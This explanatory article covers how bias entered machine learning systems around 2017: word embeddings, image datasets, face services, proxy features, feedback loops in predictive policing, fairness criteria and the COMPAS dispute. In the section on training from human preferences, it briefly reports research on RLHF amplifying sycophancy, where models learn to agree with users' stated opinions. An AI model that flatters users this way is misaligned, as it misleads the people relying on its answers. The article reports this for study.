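# Bias in machine learning systems built by research labs: sources, measurement and mitigation around 2017

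## What "bias" meant in 2017 and which systems were in question

Bias in machine learning is an unfair or harmful systematic difference in how a system treats or portrays groups of people. Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which programs learn rules from examples, whereas older software followed rules written by a programmer. Around 2017, researchers began to report bias in systems from some of the strongest laboratories. Word vectors from Google and Stanford associated occupations with one sex, image classifiers did worse on photographs from poorer countries, and commercial face-analysis services made far more mistakes about darker-skinned women than about lighter-skinned men. Other developers downloaded these systems, or paid to use them over the internet, and built products with them, so a flaw in one system could affect many products.

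### How a model learns from examples

Suppose a bank wants to predict which borrowers will fail to repay a loan, and has records of 1,200 old loans. Each record includes facts about the borrower, such as income, existing debt and years in the current job. These are the features. The label is the recorded outcome, which is whether the borrower repaid or defaulted. A model is a formula that uses the features to guess the label. The numbers in the formula, such as the weight given to debt, are arbitrary at first, and training adjusts them a little at a time to bring the guesses closer to the labels. The objective is the quantity that training reduces, often the average error over all the examples. This whole procedure is called supervised learning.

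A formula with enough adjustable numbers could memorise its examples and still be useless for new customers. So the bank trains the formula on 1,000 of the loans and tests it on the other 200, called the test set. Laboratories usually publish the error rate on a test set like this.

A model can be equally accurate for two groups but make different kinds of mistakes about each. Take sex, which is a protected attribute, meaning a trait on which unequal treatment is a legal or moral concern (race is another). Say the test set holds 100 women and 100 men, 20 people in each group defaulted, and the model makes 10 mistakes in each group, so it is 90% accurate for both. A mistake is a false positive if the model flags someone who repaid as a defaulter, and a false negative if it passes someone who defaulted. ("Positive" refers to the outcome the model is built to detect, here default.) If 8 of the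 10 mistakes about women are false positives, against 2 of the 10 about men, the bank turns away 8 of its 80 creditworthy women and only 2 of its 80 creditworthy men. The false positive rate is then 10% for women and 2.5% for men. This can happen even when sex is not among the features, because other features may reveal it.

### One word, several meanings

Whether a bank's model is biased depends on whom one asks. Campolo, Sanfilippo and colleagues (2017) complained in the *AI Now 2017 Report* that "bias" has several meanings, which overlap in places and contradict each other in others.

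In statistics, bias is error that consistently goes in one direction. In *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (2022), published by the US standards agency NIST, Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues contrast it with random error, which may distort any single result but evens out on average. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilos too high, for example, is biased. A common cause is selection bias, where some members of a population are more likely than others to be sampled. Campolo and colleagues give the example of a program that learns to recognise the faces of one racial group and then loses accuracy on a more mixed population.

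Artificial intelligence researchers also use "bias" for something desirable. *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases* (Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016) describes bias as prior information, which any intelligent system needs. A program that reads text must start each new sentence with some expectations, including unobjectionable ones, such as that flowers are more pleasant than insects.

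Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan used the word "prejudice" for harmful biases, and described it as a special case of bias "identifiable only by its negative consequences". They concluded that no purely algorithmic method can eliminate it. Their reasoning was roughly that a learning program picks up harmless and harmful associations from the same text by the same arithmetic. A program that places flowers near pleasant words also places European American first names nearer to pleasant words than African American ones. Nothing in the numbers shows which association is harmful, because the harm depends on what happens to people when somebody acts on it, and knowledge of that has to come from outside the data. Accurate associations can be harmful too. The word vectors they studied tracked the real share of women in American occupations quite closely, which a labour economist might find useful, but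 a woman's application for an engineering job could get rejected if a program used that association to rank candidates.

The argument seems right to the extent that a person has to supply the moral judgement. Software may still be able to help once someone has supplied it, and other researchers were already trying to remove gender associations from word vectors. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan's *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, in the version *Science* published in 2017, leaves the remark about consequences out of its main text. It calls a bias "stereotyped" when it comes from parts of human culture known to lead to harmful behaviour, and uses "prejudiced" only for actions based on that bias. This wording is probably better, since word vectors can contain a stereotype for years before anyone acts on it.

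US courts have their own versions of the harmful sense. Disparate treatment, as Schwartz and colleagues describe it, is a decision that treats someone less favourably because of a protected trait. Disparate impact is when a rule that is neutral on its face harms one group more than others. The bank's model, which never saw anybody's sex, would raise a question of disparate impact even if it had no statistical bias. Campolo and colleagues warned that people may be tempted to keep the discussion to the more neutral statistical sense, and sometimes have a vested interest in doing so.

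### Kate Crawford's two kinds of harm

In December 2017, Kate Crawford, a researcher at Microsoft and co-founder of the AI Now Institute at New York University, gave an influential answer to the question of which consequences make a bias harmful. Her keynote, "The Trouble with Bias", was at NIPS (since renamed NeurIPS), a machine-learning conference that drew nearly 8,000 researchers that year, according to Wired's *Artificial Intelligence Seeks an Ethical Conscience*. Her working definition of bias was "a skew that produces a type of harm", according to Packt Hub's notes on the talk.

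Gizmodo's *AI Professor Details Real-World Dangers of Algorithm Bias* quoted Kate Crawford as saying that a harm of allocation occurs "when a system allocates or withholds a certain opportunity or resource". Her hypothetical example was a bank whose software kept refusing mortgages to women. Harms of representation occur when systems "reinforce the subordination of some groups along the lines of identity", even if no one is denied a loan or a job. For example, Google's photo service labelled some Black people as gorillas in 2015, and camera software reported that East Asian people were blinking when they were smiling.

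*Bias I*, a set of online notes, reproduces Crawford's comparison, in which allocation is immediate, discrete, transactional and easy to quantify, while representation is long-term, diffuse, cultural and difficult to formalise. An auditor can count refused mortgages, but it is much harder to measure the effect of ten years of image searches in which nearly every chief executive is a man. That difference had shaped the research. Crawford told a Microsoft Research (2018) podcast that she, Solon Barocas, Hanna Wallach and Aaron Shapiro had gone through the computer science papers on bias, and that these dealt with the allocation of jobs, bail and credit.

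A harm of representation can lead to a harm of allocation. Crawford's example was a 2013 study by Latanya Sweeney, who found that searches for names common among Black Americans tended to bring up advertisements for criminal background checks. Linking these names with crime is a harm of representation, and an employer who sees the advertisements when looking up an applicant may then decide not to hire them.

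Crawford further divided representational harms into stereotyping, failure of recognition, denigration, under-representation and ex-nomination, in which the dominant group is treated as the norm because it goes unnamed. *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (2019) later adopted the split between allocation and representation, and *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* (Katzman, Wang and colleagues, 2022) identified four types of representational harm that image-tagging systems can cause.

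The boundary is not sharp. Crawford classed software that cannot find a dark-skinned face in a photograph as a failure of recognition, but the same software in an automatic passport gate also affects who gets through. The distinction is most useful for judging what a study can establish. Research on word vectors or a collection of photographs can show a stereotype or a gap in accuracy between groups, but not whether anyone was refused a loan or lost a job as a result, because that depends on what people later built with them.

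### The systems

A lab-built system is a model, dataset or service that a company or university research group made or released. Much of the work on bias from around 2017 is about the same few systems.

- Google researchers put out word2vec in July 2013. It is a tool that turns a body of text into a word embedding, a table that gives each word a list of numbers, or vector. Google's *word2vec* page also offers ready-made vectors for 3 million words and phrases, which came from about 100 billion words of Google News.
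- GloVe is Stanford's counterpart, first released in August 2014. The largest set of vectors that the Stanford NLP Group published then came from 840 billion tokens (roughly, words) of Common Crawl, a giant collection of web pages.
- ImageNet, which Fei-Fei Li and colleagues presented in 2009, is a collection of millions of images with labels from thousands of classes. Vijayanarasimhan and Natsev (2016), in *Announcing YouTube-8M*, credited datasets of this kind with a significant speed-up in research on images.
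- Open Images is Google's own collection. Krasin and Duerig (2016), in *Introducing the Open Images Dataset*, announced links to about 9 million images with labels from more than 6,000 categories. Google also gave away classifiers of its Inception design, ready trained on ImageNet or on Open Images.
- MS-COCO, from Microsoft and university researchers in 2014, consists of photographs of everyday scenes, with outlines around the objects and captions that people wrote.
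- Face-analysis services were on sale from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, among others. A customer sends in a photograph and gets back, for example, a guess at the person's gender.
- Jigsaw, a unit of Google's parent company, opened its comment scorer, Perspective, in February 2017. It rates how likely readers are to find a comment toxic.

Word embeddings are made without hand-labeled data. The word2vec program learns vectors that help to predict the other words in a sentence, and words that appear in similar contexts end up with vectors that point in similar directions. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. In an example from Google, the nearest words to "france" are "spain" (0.68), "belgium" (0.67) and "netherlands" (0.65). Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding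 the vector for "woman" gives a result close to the vector for "queen". Researchers could use the same arithmetic to find other associations with men and women in the vectors.

### Whether skill and size were any protection

Concern about biased software predated these systems. In "Bias in Computer Systems" (1996), Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum traced such bias to prejudices that existed before a system was built, technical constraints, and use in settings the designers did not foresee. From 2014, a series of workshops on Fairness, Accountability and Transparency in Machine Learning (FAT/ML) gave computer scientists a regular venue for the subject, and NIPS added a subject area on it for its 2017 meeting, according to Microsoft's *Debugging data*.

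The 2017 studies tested whether skilled builders and large datasets protect a system from bias. Many people expected that they would. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues described a default assumption that computation would be neutral because it derives from mathematics. *What does it really mean for an algorithm to be biased?*, an essay in the online magazine The Gradient, describes optimists who consider algorithmic reasoning objective in every situation. The expectation is plausible, since a careless start-up with 500 photographs might make crude errors that Google, with 9 million, would avoid.

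Collecting more examples reduces random error, but it doesn't correct a sample that over-represents some groups. In the Microsoft Research interview, Crawford gave the example of using Twitter messages to follow natural disasters, where hundreds of thousands of data points are little help if they all come from affluent people in cities. Good engineers can reduce the average error on a test set, but if the test set comes from the same source as the training data, it has the same gaps, and they won't show up in the published score. Hanna Wallach, a programme chair of NIPS that year, advised anyone choosing a dataset to ask whether it represents the population they want to model.

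This reasoning shows only that skill and size do not guarantee unbiased systems. Whether the actual systems were biased had to be measured. Auditing a dataset can show who appears in the photographs, but not how they will affect a model. A test of a commercial service can reveal unequal error rates, though it usually doesn't identify their cause.

### Why reuse mattered

The word2vec page carries a disclaimer that the project is "NOT a Google product" and is for research purposes only, but it also has a recommendation to use the vectors as features in many language-processing and machine-learning applications. Such reuse was normal. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues downloaded GloVe's ready-made vectors instead of training their own because they wanted to study the effects that real applications would inherit.

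They also gave a deliberately crude example of how a program can inherit bias. The program rates film reviews by measuring how close each word lies to a list of positive words and a list of negative ones, then adding up the scores. European American names lie closer to the positive words than African American names do. A sentence about an actor with a European American name therefore scores higher than the same sentence with an African American name, although the programmer never chose this and might never notice it.

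Datasets can also inherit mistakes from models. *An Update to Open Images* (Ferrari, 2017) explained that a computer vision model similar to the one Google sold as Cloud Vision produced the first labels for the 9 million training images. People had verified the labels for a separate validation set of 167,000 images. Any systematic mistake in the model's labels could therefore pass into every classifier trained on them. *No Classification without Representation* (Shankar et al., 2017) added that ImageNet and Open Images had specific purposes, and that problems may arise only when people use them for others.

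Customers of a paid service know less about the model, since they did not build it and often cannot see how it works, a point Packt Hub took from Crawford's talk. Campolo and colleagues wanted public agencies in criminal justice, health care, welfare and education to stop using pre-trained models that nobody had reviewed or validated. Open release at least allows inspection, and outsiders were able to test GloVe because anyone can download it. A correction to a shared component could also, in principle, reach many products at once. Further training can weaken or worsen a component's stereotypes, so the finished product may behave differently from the component.

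Some of these components are still in use. Stanford published new GloVe vectors in July 2025, and Carlson, Bauer and Manning (2025) note in *A New Pair of GloVes* that such vectors remain valuable where data or computing power is scarce, although newer kinds of language model have overtaken them elsewhere. They also concede that the 2014 release did not carefully document which data it used or how the text was processed. *A comprehensive overview of deep learning models for object detection from videos/images* (2026) lists the fourth version of Open Images, with 9.2 million images, among the datasets for training and testing object detectors.

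## Theory: how training data and objectives make a model biased

Most explanations of these flaws are older than the studies that measured them. In *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, Barocas and Selbst (2014) examined how each step in building a predictive model could disadvantage a group without anyone intending it. Their essay, which the *California Law Review* published in 2016, is about American employment law, so most of their cases come from hiring. But the same mechanisms also apply to photo classifiers and language models.

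### Too few examples of a group

A model learns only patterns that occur often enough in its training data to stand out from chance, so groups that rarely appear in the data tend to get worse predictions. *Mirror, Mirror, on the Wall, Who’s the Fairest of Them All?*, an essay on fairness in AI, describes a smartphone app that collected data on potholes so that a city could fix them. People in lower-income neighbourhoods were less likely to have smartphones, so the data understated the number of potholes on their streets.

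*Written Testimony of Solon Barocas* (Barocas and Selbst, 2015), given to the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, describes similar gaps in employers' records. A firm that has turned away older applicants for years has few records of older people doing the job well. These gaps matter most when the signs of a good worker differ between groups. If the few older employees who excel have different credentials from the many younger employees who excel, a model will learn to select for the younger employees' credentials.

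### How minimising average error can sacrifice a group

The training objective can produce a high error rate for a small group whose data follow a different pattern from the majority's. For example, suppose a model has to predict a yes/no outcome for 1,000 people, 900 in group A and 100 in group B, from a single yes/no feature, x. Half of each group has x = 1. In group A, 90% of people with x = 1 have the positive outcome, compared with 10% of people with x = 0. In group B the relationship is reversed, with 20% for x = 1 and 80% for x = 0.

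| | Group A | Group B | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive outcomes when x = 1 | 405 of 450 | 10 of 50 | 415 of 500 |
| Positive outcomes when x = 0 | 45 of 450 | 40 of 50 | 85 of 500 |
| Errors of the best single rule | 90 (10%) | 80 (80%) | 170 (17%) |
| Errors of a rule that also uses the group | 90 (10%) | 20 (20%) | 110 (11%) |

Suppose the model has no information about which group each person belongs to. Most people with x = 1 had the positive outcome and most people with x = 0 did not, so the best single rule is to predict "positive" only when x = 1. This rule is wrong for 17% of people, compared with 50% for predicting the same outcome for everyone and 83% for reversing the rule. Training therefore produces a rule that is wrong for 80% of group B, whereas random guessing would be wrong for about half of them. This happens even though every label in the data is correct, and the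 developer can still report an overall accuracy of 83%.

More data in the same proportions would change nothing, since 9,000 and 1,000 people would give the same percentages. Equal numbers would not help either. With 500 people in each group, 275 of the 500 with x = 1 have the positive outcome, because x is a stronger signal in group A than in group B. The same rule therefore still makes the fewest errors overall, and it is still wrong about 80% of group B. The opposite rule does better only when group B makes up more than four-sevenths of the data, and it is wrong about 90% of group A. A developer could change the objective to require equal error rates, but then no rule that uses x alone can do better than a coin toss for either group.

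A rule that also uses group membership does help, cutting the total error to 11%, although in American hiring it could count as disparate treatment. Group B's error rate is still twice group A's because x is less informative about its members, and closing that gap would require another feature. Barocas and Selbst called this the problem of granularity. Their example was the reputation of an applicant's university, which employers weigh heavily because it is easy to find out. Members of some protected groups graduate from prestigious universities less often, so an employer who relies on reputation will overlook more of the capable people in those groups.

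The numbers are deliberately extreme, and few real features predict opposite outcomes in different groups. When a feature predicts the same outcome in both groups but less strongly in the smaller one, the single rule reduces accuracy for the smaller group by less.

### Labels that record past decisions

When the label is a decision that somebody made, training rewards the model for matching that decision. If an employer has consistently rejected graduates of women's colleges or historically Black colleges, a model trained on those decisions will count such a degree against new applicants. Barocas and Selbst also imagined an employer who rates disabled workers below colleagues who perform no better. A model trained on those ratings cannot detect the unfairness, because the ratings are its only definition of good performance.

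James Grimmelmann's review of the essay for Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, describes an admissions program at St George's Hospital in London that reproduced the staff's biased decisions with 90% to 95% fidelity. By the usual standard of machine learning, that is a success, because a test set made up of the same staff's decisions counts the prejudiced ones as correct. Barocas and Selbst warned that there is often no obvious way to adjust such records, partly because nobody knows what a fair employer would have decided.

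### A target that stands in for the real goal

To train a model to identify "good" workers, an employer has to define "good" by something recorded in a database, such as sales or years with the firm. This measure is called the target variable. Reasonable people will disagree about which one to choose, and each choice can affect protected groups differently.

The clearest evidence of the harm a poor choice can do came from American health care. Many US health systems give patients with complex needs extra attention from trained staff. These programmes are expensive, so the health systems use commercial software to help choose the patients. Industry estimates suggest that this type of software scores about 200 million people a year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one widely used product. Outsiders usually have to guess how such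 software works from its outputs, but Obermeyer and colleagues had the product's risk scores, the data that went into them and the patients' medical records.

Their main sample was 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. A score above the 97th percentile automatically identified a patient for the programme, and one above the 55th led to a referral to the patient's doctor, who considered whether to enrol them. If the score measured need, Black and White patients with the same score would be about equally ill. But at the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, 26.3% more than the average of 3.8 among White patients.

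The bias came from the software's target variable, the cost of a patient's care, because the health system spends less on Black patients than on equally sick White patients. Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* gives some of the researchers' reasons. People of colour are more likely to have low incomes, and poorer patients use medical services less even when insured, partly because of time and distance. Across the whole sample, Black patients had 58% more active illnesses than White patients but cost only 12% more.

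Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of the patients whom the software picked automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%. Simply comparing the 17.7% with the Black share of the whole sample, about 12%, would have missed the problem, because Black patients looked over-represented. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* adds that the model would have passed a conventional validation, because cost is reliable and well measured. When Obermeyer's team retrained the algorithm to predict a combination of health and cost, the bias fell by 84%, according to HealthExec.

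*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* notes that the study covers a single algorithm at one medical centre. The size of the gap may well differ elsewhere. But the mechanism needs only a model that predicts cost and a health system that spends unequally on equally sick people, so other tools that predict cost are likely to have a similar gap.

When a model is trained to predict a poor proxy for the outcome that matters, extra information can make it worse at predicting that outcome. Julian Nyarko and two Harvard colleagues argue against the "kitchen sink" approach, in which developers give a risk model every feature they can find, according to Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI). Suppose a court wants to know who will commit another crime but has records only of who was arrested again. If police make arrests more readily in one neighbourhood, adding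 people's addresses improves the model's predictions of arrests but may worsen its predictions of crime.

### Proxies, and the plan of deleting the protected attribute

Deleting race or sex from the data often fails to prevent bias because other features carry the same information. Computer scientists call these redundant encodings. Friedman and Nissenbaum's 1996 paper gave the example of loan software that marks down applicants from "undesirable" neighbourhoods. If one postcode is 90% Black and the next 90% White, an address almost reveals race. A model can also infer race or sex by combining dozens of features that are each only weakly related to it.

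Falaah Arif Khan, Eleni Manis and Julia Stoyanovich describe an algorithm that had no information about applicants' gender but discriminated by inferring it, in a paper reprinted in Stoyanovich's course reader *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness* (2025). The algorithm disadvantaged men with long hair along with most of the women, and it favored women with short hair. They also discuss "Ban the Box", a US campaign for laws against asking about criminal records at the first stage of a job application. Field studies found that employers without this information guessed from the applicant's demographic group, which hurt young Black men who had no record.

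Deleting the attribute can also harm the group it is meant to protect. In the worked example, the rule without the group column is wrong for 80% of group B.

Deleting the proxies as well can make a model less accurate, because a proxy may be a good predictor. Evolv, which built software to predict how soon employees would quit, found that the distance between home and workplace was one of the best predictors. It dropped this feature because American housing is racially segregated, so distance could stand in for race. Barocas and Selbst told the Commission that other companies kept it. They described proxy effects as a case of models being "too good", because the predictions accurately reflect an unequal society. They knew of no obvious way to decide how strongly a feature must correlate with race before an employer should drop it. Employers could also use proxies to hide deliberate discrimination,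 but Barocas and Selbst thought this less pressing, because intent is already so hard to prove that a prejudiced employer would gain little by hiding it.

### Reporting bias in text

Language models and word embeddings learn from text, and people tend to mention what is unusual when they write. A writer may call a woman "a nurse" and her colleague "a male nurse". Suppose a collection of texts mentions 90 female nurses and 10 male ones, and writers specify the sex of five of the men and one of the women. A program that counts adjacent word pairs will find "male nurse" five times as often as "female nurse", although women outnumber men nine to one.

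Other words have the opposite effect. The same texts probably contain "she" near "nurse" far more often than "he", so the net effect on a word vector depends on which words the program counts and has to be measured. For occupations the distortion seems to have been modest, since Caliskan and colleagues found that word vectors closely matched real employment figures. It may matter more for traits that writers rarely mention when they are typical. For example, texts refer to "a Black lawyer" but just "a lawyer" when the lawyer is White, which is one way Crawford's "ex-nomination" can enter a model.

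### Feedback loops

Once a model is in use, its decisions affect the data used to train its next version. For example, a firm finds out how well applicants perform only if it hires them. *Oxford Handbook on AI Ethics Book Chapter on Race and Gender* (2019) argues that hiring tools that learn from past decisions produce still more biased records, and then learn from those.

Researchers have studied the loop most closely in predictive policing, where software uses past crime records to direct patrols. In 2016 Kristian Lum and William Isaac simulated the use of one such product, PredPol, against drug crime in Oakland, California. In the simulation, it repeatedly sent police to the same predominantly Black neighbourhoods. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) uses a mathematical model to explain why this happens.

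One model of predictive policing uses an urn of red and black balls, with one colour for each of two neighbourhoods. The mix of colours represents the system's current estimate of where crime happens. Every day someone draws a ball at random, one police officer patrols the neighbourhood of that colour, and the ball goes back. If the officer discovers a crime, another ball of the same colour goes in. Crime in the neighbourhood the officer did not visit that day adds no ball.

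If both neighbourhoods have the same crime rate, the urn does not reliably settle on an even split. Its final share of red balls is a random draw from a beta distribution whose only parameters are the starting numbers of red and black balls. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every final split is equally likely.

The result is worse when the two neighbourhoods have different crime rates. If the officer finds a crime on 10% of visits to one and 11% of visits to the other, the second should get about 52% of the patrols, assuming patrols should be proportional to crime. In the model, it eventually gets all of them, because its slightly higher rate adds balls slightly faster, which leads to more visits and therefore more balls.

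Ensign and colleagues then ran the urn model with estimates for Oakland. The neighbourhood with the most recorded incidents should have received 56.7% of patrols when paired with the neighbourhood that had the second most, and 61.0% when paired with a randomly chosen one. In both simulations, its share of patrols went to 100%.

Crimes that residents report partly correct the problem, because they enter the data no matter where the officer is sent. How much they help depends on the weight they are given. In the example with rates of 10% and 11%, weighting reports and police discoveries equally lowers the second neighbourhood's share to about 54% by the paper's formula, which is close to correct. This assumes that residents everywhere report crime at its true rate, and Ensign and colleagues acknowledged considerable evidence that they do not.

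Their remedy was to discard some of the discoveries. If police spend 90% of their time in one of two neighbourhoods, the system should ignore 90% of the crimes they find there and 10% of those they find in the other. With this filter, the simulated urns moved towards the correct shares. In simulations, PredPol's algorithm was erratic without the filter, but with it the predictions stayed around the correct values, though with a lot of noise. The filter relies on police discovering crime at its true rate wherever they go. If they look harder in some places, the feedback loop remains and the fix may fail. The simulations explain how a runaway loop can arise, but they do not measure one in a real police department.

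### Is bias only a data problem?

Barocas and Selbst wrote that "an algorithm is only as good as the data it works with", and many developers think bias comes mainly from the data. A good argument for this view is that the same training procedure, which doesn't refer to race or sex, can produce a fair model from one dataset and an unfair one from another. In the health care case, changing the label removed most of the bias.

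In *Moving beyond “algorithmic bias is a data problem”* (2021), the machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker argued that choices about the model can also cause or worsen bias, and that better data can achieve only so much. *Bias in the Machine?*, an article from 2026, restates two conditions that she thought any repair of the data must meet. Developers need to know in advance which sensitive attributes are responsible for the harm, and they need complete and reliable labels for those attributes. Developers rarely have either. For example, a collection of millions of photographs from the web seldom records each person's race.

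When data is imperfect, the design of the model affects who suffers from the flaws. One of Hooker's examples was the length of training. Training tends to reduce the error on common patterns first, because they account for most of the average error, so a developer who stops as soon as the average looks good may leave a small group with poor predictions. Another example was differential privacy, a family of techniques that limit how much any one person's record can influence a model, usually by adding random noise. The noise may erase a pattern that rests on 50 people, even though a pattern shared by 100,000 will survive it.

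Hooker seems right that the design matters, but this does not make it more important than the data. Part of the disagreement is over what counts as data. In the worked example every label was correct, and group B's errors came from an objective based only on the average and from the lack of a group column. The hospital's cost records may also have been accurate, and the mistake was using them to measure need. People made these choices, so a laboratory that blames "the data" leaves out its own part in the result.

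### Training from human preferences

The objective has become more important with today's language models. Many developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which raters compare two answers to the same question and pick the better one. A separate reward model learns to give higher scores to the kind of answer they pick. Developers then train the language model to produce high-scoring answers, usually with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. The raters' choices are labels, and the score stands in for an answer's quality.

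*MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) reports a result similar to the worked example. Its experiments varied the relative size of two groups of users with different preferences. When one group was much larger, a single reward model failed to capture the smaller group's preferences.

The penalty can add a bias that does not come from the raters. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) considers a question with two possible answers. In its formula, the final probability of each answer is proportional to its probability under the starting model multiplied by the reward model's preference for it. If 60% of raters prefer the first answer, the reward model reflects this exactly, and the starting model gave that answer 90% of the time, the products are 0.54 and 0.04. The trained model then gives the first answer 93% of the time and the second, which 40% of raters prefer, only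 7% of the time. If the starting model never gave the second answer, the trained model never gives it either, however many raters prefer it. The paper calls this extreme case "preference collapse".

Optimisation can also enlarge a small bias in the ratings. Raters may favour answers that agree with the opinion in the user's question. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) shows how this preference produces higher rewards for agreement, an effect that further training can amplify. The analysis leaves out small-sample noise and the reward model's limits, so collecting more comparisons from the same kind of raters would not remove the bias. Both the data and the objective contribute to it. The survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes a similar effect on opinions, in which stronger optimisation concentrates on a few high-scoring answers and amplifies majority views.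 One proposed remedy is to train separate reward models for different parts of the population.

Reward models can also prefer stereotypes. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) found that reward models matched the opinions of several demographic groups poorly and could systematically reward harmful stereotypes. Prompting them to take a particular group's view did not fully correct this. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) found that leading reward models preferred sentences that contradict stereotypes about race and religion, but preferred stereotypical sentences about gender and professions. Because these biases run in opposite directions, a combined score could be close to zero. Of five models that the paper analysed in depth, the one that appeared least biased on one dataset had the strongest preference for gender stereotypes on another.

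## Theory: definitions of fairness and why they conflict

The bank's model in the loan example was 90% accurate for both women and men, but it rejected four times as many creditworthy women as creditworthy men. Whether that makes the model unfair depends on which measure should be equal for both groups. Computer scientists have proposed many such measures, and in 2016 several teams proved that some of the most popular ones can almost never all be equal at once. A dispute about software that predicts crime prompted their work.

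### Criteria that compare groups

Take a bank that decides on loans. Let A be the applicant's group (0 or 1). Let Y be 1 if the applicant would repay and 0 if not, and let D be 1 if the bank lends and 0 if it refuses. S is the model's score, and P is a probability, which in practice means a share of people. (Repayment is the "positive" outcome here, not default, because it is the one that ought to earn someone a loan.)

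| Criterion | Formula |
|---|---|
| Demographic parity | P(D = 1 given A = 0) = P(D = 1 given A = 1) |
| Equalized odds | P(D = 1 given Y = y, A = 0) = P(D = 1 given Y = y, A = 1), for y = 0 and for y = 1 |
| Equal opportunity | P(D = 1 given Y = 1, A = 0) = P(D = 1 given Y = 1, A = 1) |
| Predictive parity | P(Y = 1 given D = 1, A = 0) = P(Y = 1 given D = 1, A = 1) |
| Calibration | P(Y = 1 given S = s, A = 0) = P(Y = 1 given S = s, A = 1), for every score s |

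Suppose that 80 of 100 women and 60 of 100 men would repay a loan. Demographic parity requires the bank to lend to the same number of each, so even a bank that knew exactly who would repay could not lend to just those people. If it lent to 60 of each, it would refuse 20 creditworthy women, and if it lent to 80 of each, 20 men would default. But demographic parity permits a bank to choose 60 women by careful study and 60 men by lottery. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, pointed out that something like this can happen without malice when a bank has little data on one group.

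Under equalized odds, creditworthy people must have the same chance of a loan in both groups, and so must people who would default. This definition allows perfect predictions and rules out a model that works well only for the majority. It does not ensure good decisions, since a bank that tosses a coin for every applicant also satisfies it.

Equal opportunity drops the condition on people who would default. The bank must approve creditworthy women and men at the same rate, but it may lend to half of the men who would default and hardly any of the women who would. Hardt and colleagues offered this weaker version because it usually reduces the bank's accuracy less.

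Calibration requires a score to mean the same thing in both groups. The philosopher Robert Long gives an example of a crime-prediction score that lacks it in *Fairness in machine learning* (2020). Among defendants with a score of 8, a Black defendant has a 40% chance of being a false positive and a White defendant has a 20% chance. A judge who detained everyone with an 8 would be wrong about Black defendants twice as often as about White defendants.

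A bank can still discriminate with calibrated scores. In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) imagine a bank that scores applicants by postcode alone. If Black and White residents of the same postcode default equally often, the scores are calibrated. But if Black applicants mostly live where defaults are common, the bank can refuse nearly all of them, including people whose income and credit history would have qualified them for a loan. American banks once did much the same, a practice known as redlining that is now illegal.

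Predictive parity is calibration applied to yes/no predictions. A calibrated score from 1 to 10 can fail predictive parity when a cut-off turns it into a yes/no prediction, because the people above the cut-off may mostly score just above it in one group and near the top in the other.

### Criteria for individuals

A bank could meet most of these criteria and still treat two nearly identical applicants differently, because the criteria only compare averages. In 2012 Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed individual fairness, which requires that similar people be treated similarly. It relies on a distance, d(x, x′), that measures how alike two people are for the task at hand. Their chances of getting a loan may differ by no more than that distance. Hardt and colleagues objected that a suitable distance can be hard to find. For instance, it is hard to say how far apart a nurse with steady wages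 and a shopkeeper with a higher but irregular income should be. Choosing that distance already decides most of what counts as fair.

Matt Kusner and colleagues proposed counterfactual fairness in 2017. *Fairness and Machine Fairness* summarizes it as requiring that a decision would have been the same had the person belonged to a different group. Testing this requires a theory of what causes what, because a person of another race might also have had a different address, school and income, and changing only the entry for race on the form would miss those differences. The standard is also strict, since a loan model that relies on income will normally fail it if race affects income.

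### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS is a risk-assessment tool that Northpointe (called Equivant since 2017) sold to American courts. Although a vendor built it rather than a research lab, the mathematics that came out of the dispute over it applies to any classifier. COMPAS scores each defendant's risk of reoffending from 1 to 10, based on 137 questions. The answers come from the defendant or from criminal records, and none of the questions is about race.

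In May 2016 the American newsroom ProPublica reported that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Larson, Mattu and colleagues (2016), in *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, explained how they had checked. They obtained the scores of everyone assessed in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, and matched them to court records by name and date of birth. They counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending, leaving out traffic tickets and some other minor matters, and they treated any score of 5 or more as "higher risk". These are ProPublica's figures:

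| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Rated higher risk, among those who did not reoffend (false positive rate) | 805 of 1,795 (45%) | 349 of 1,488 (23%) |
| Rated low risk, among those who reoffended (false negative rate) | 532 of 1,901 (28%) | 461 of 966 (48%) |
| Reoffended, among those rated higher risk (positive predictive value) | 1,369 of 2,174 (63%) | 505 of 854 (59%) |

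ProPublica based its case on error rates. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have a higher-risk rating. Northpointe replied that COMPAS had predictive parity, because a higher-risk rating was right about equally often for both groups. It argued that the unequal errors were "a natural consequence of using unbiased scoring rules" for groups whose scores are distributed differently.

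ProPublica answered by quoting the Columbia statistician Andrew Gelman, who thought that such a system might be unbiased from the sentencer's perspective but biased from the defendant's.

Both sides' numbers were correct, so researchers wondered whether a better tool could satisfy both. According to ProPublica's *Bias in Criminal Risk Scores Is Mathematically Inevitable, Researchers Say*, the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg hoped to reduce the false positives without making the ratings less reliable. He and two colleagues downloaded the Broward County data and found that they could not. By the end of 2016, four groups working independently had reached the same conclusion.

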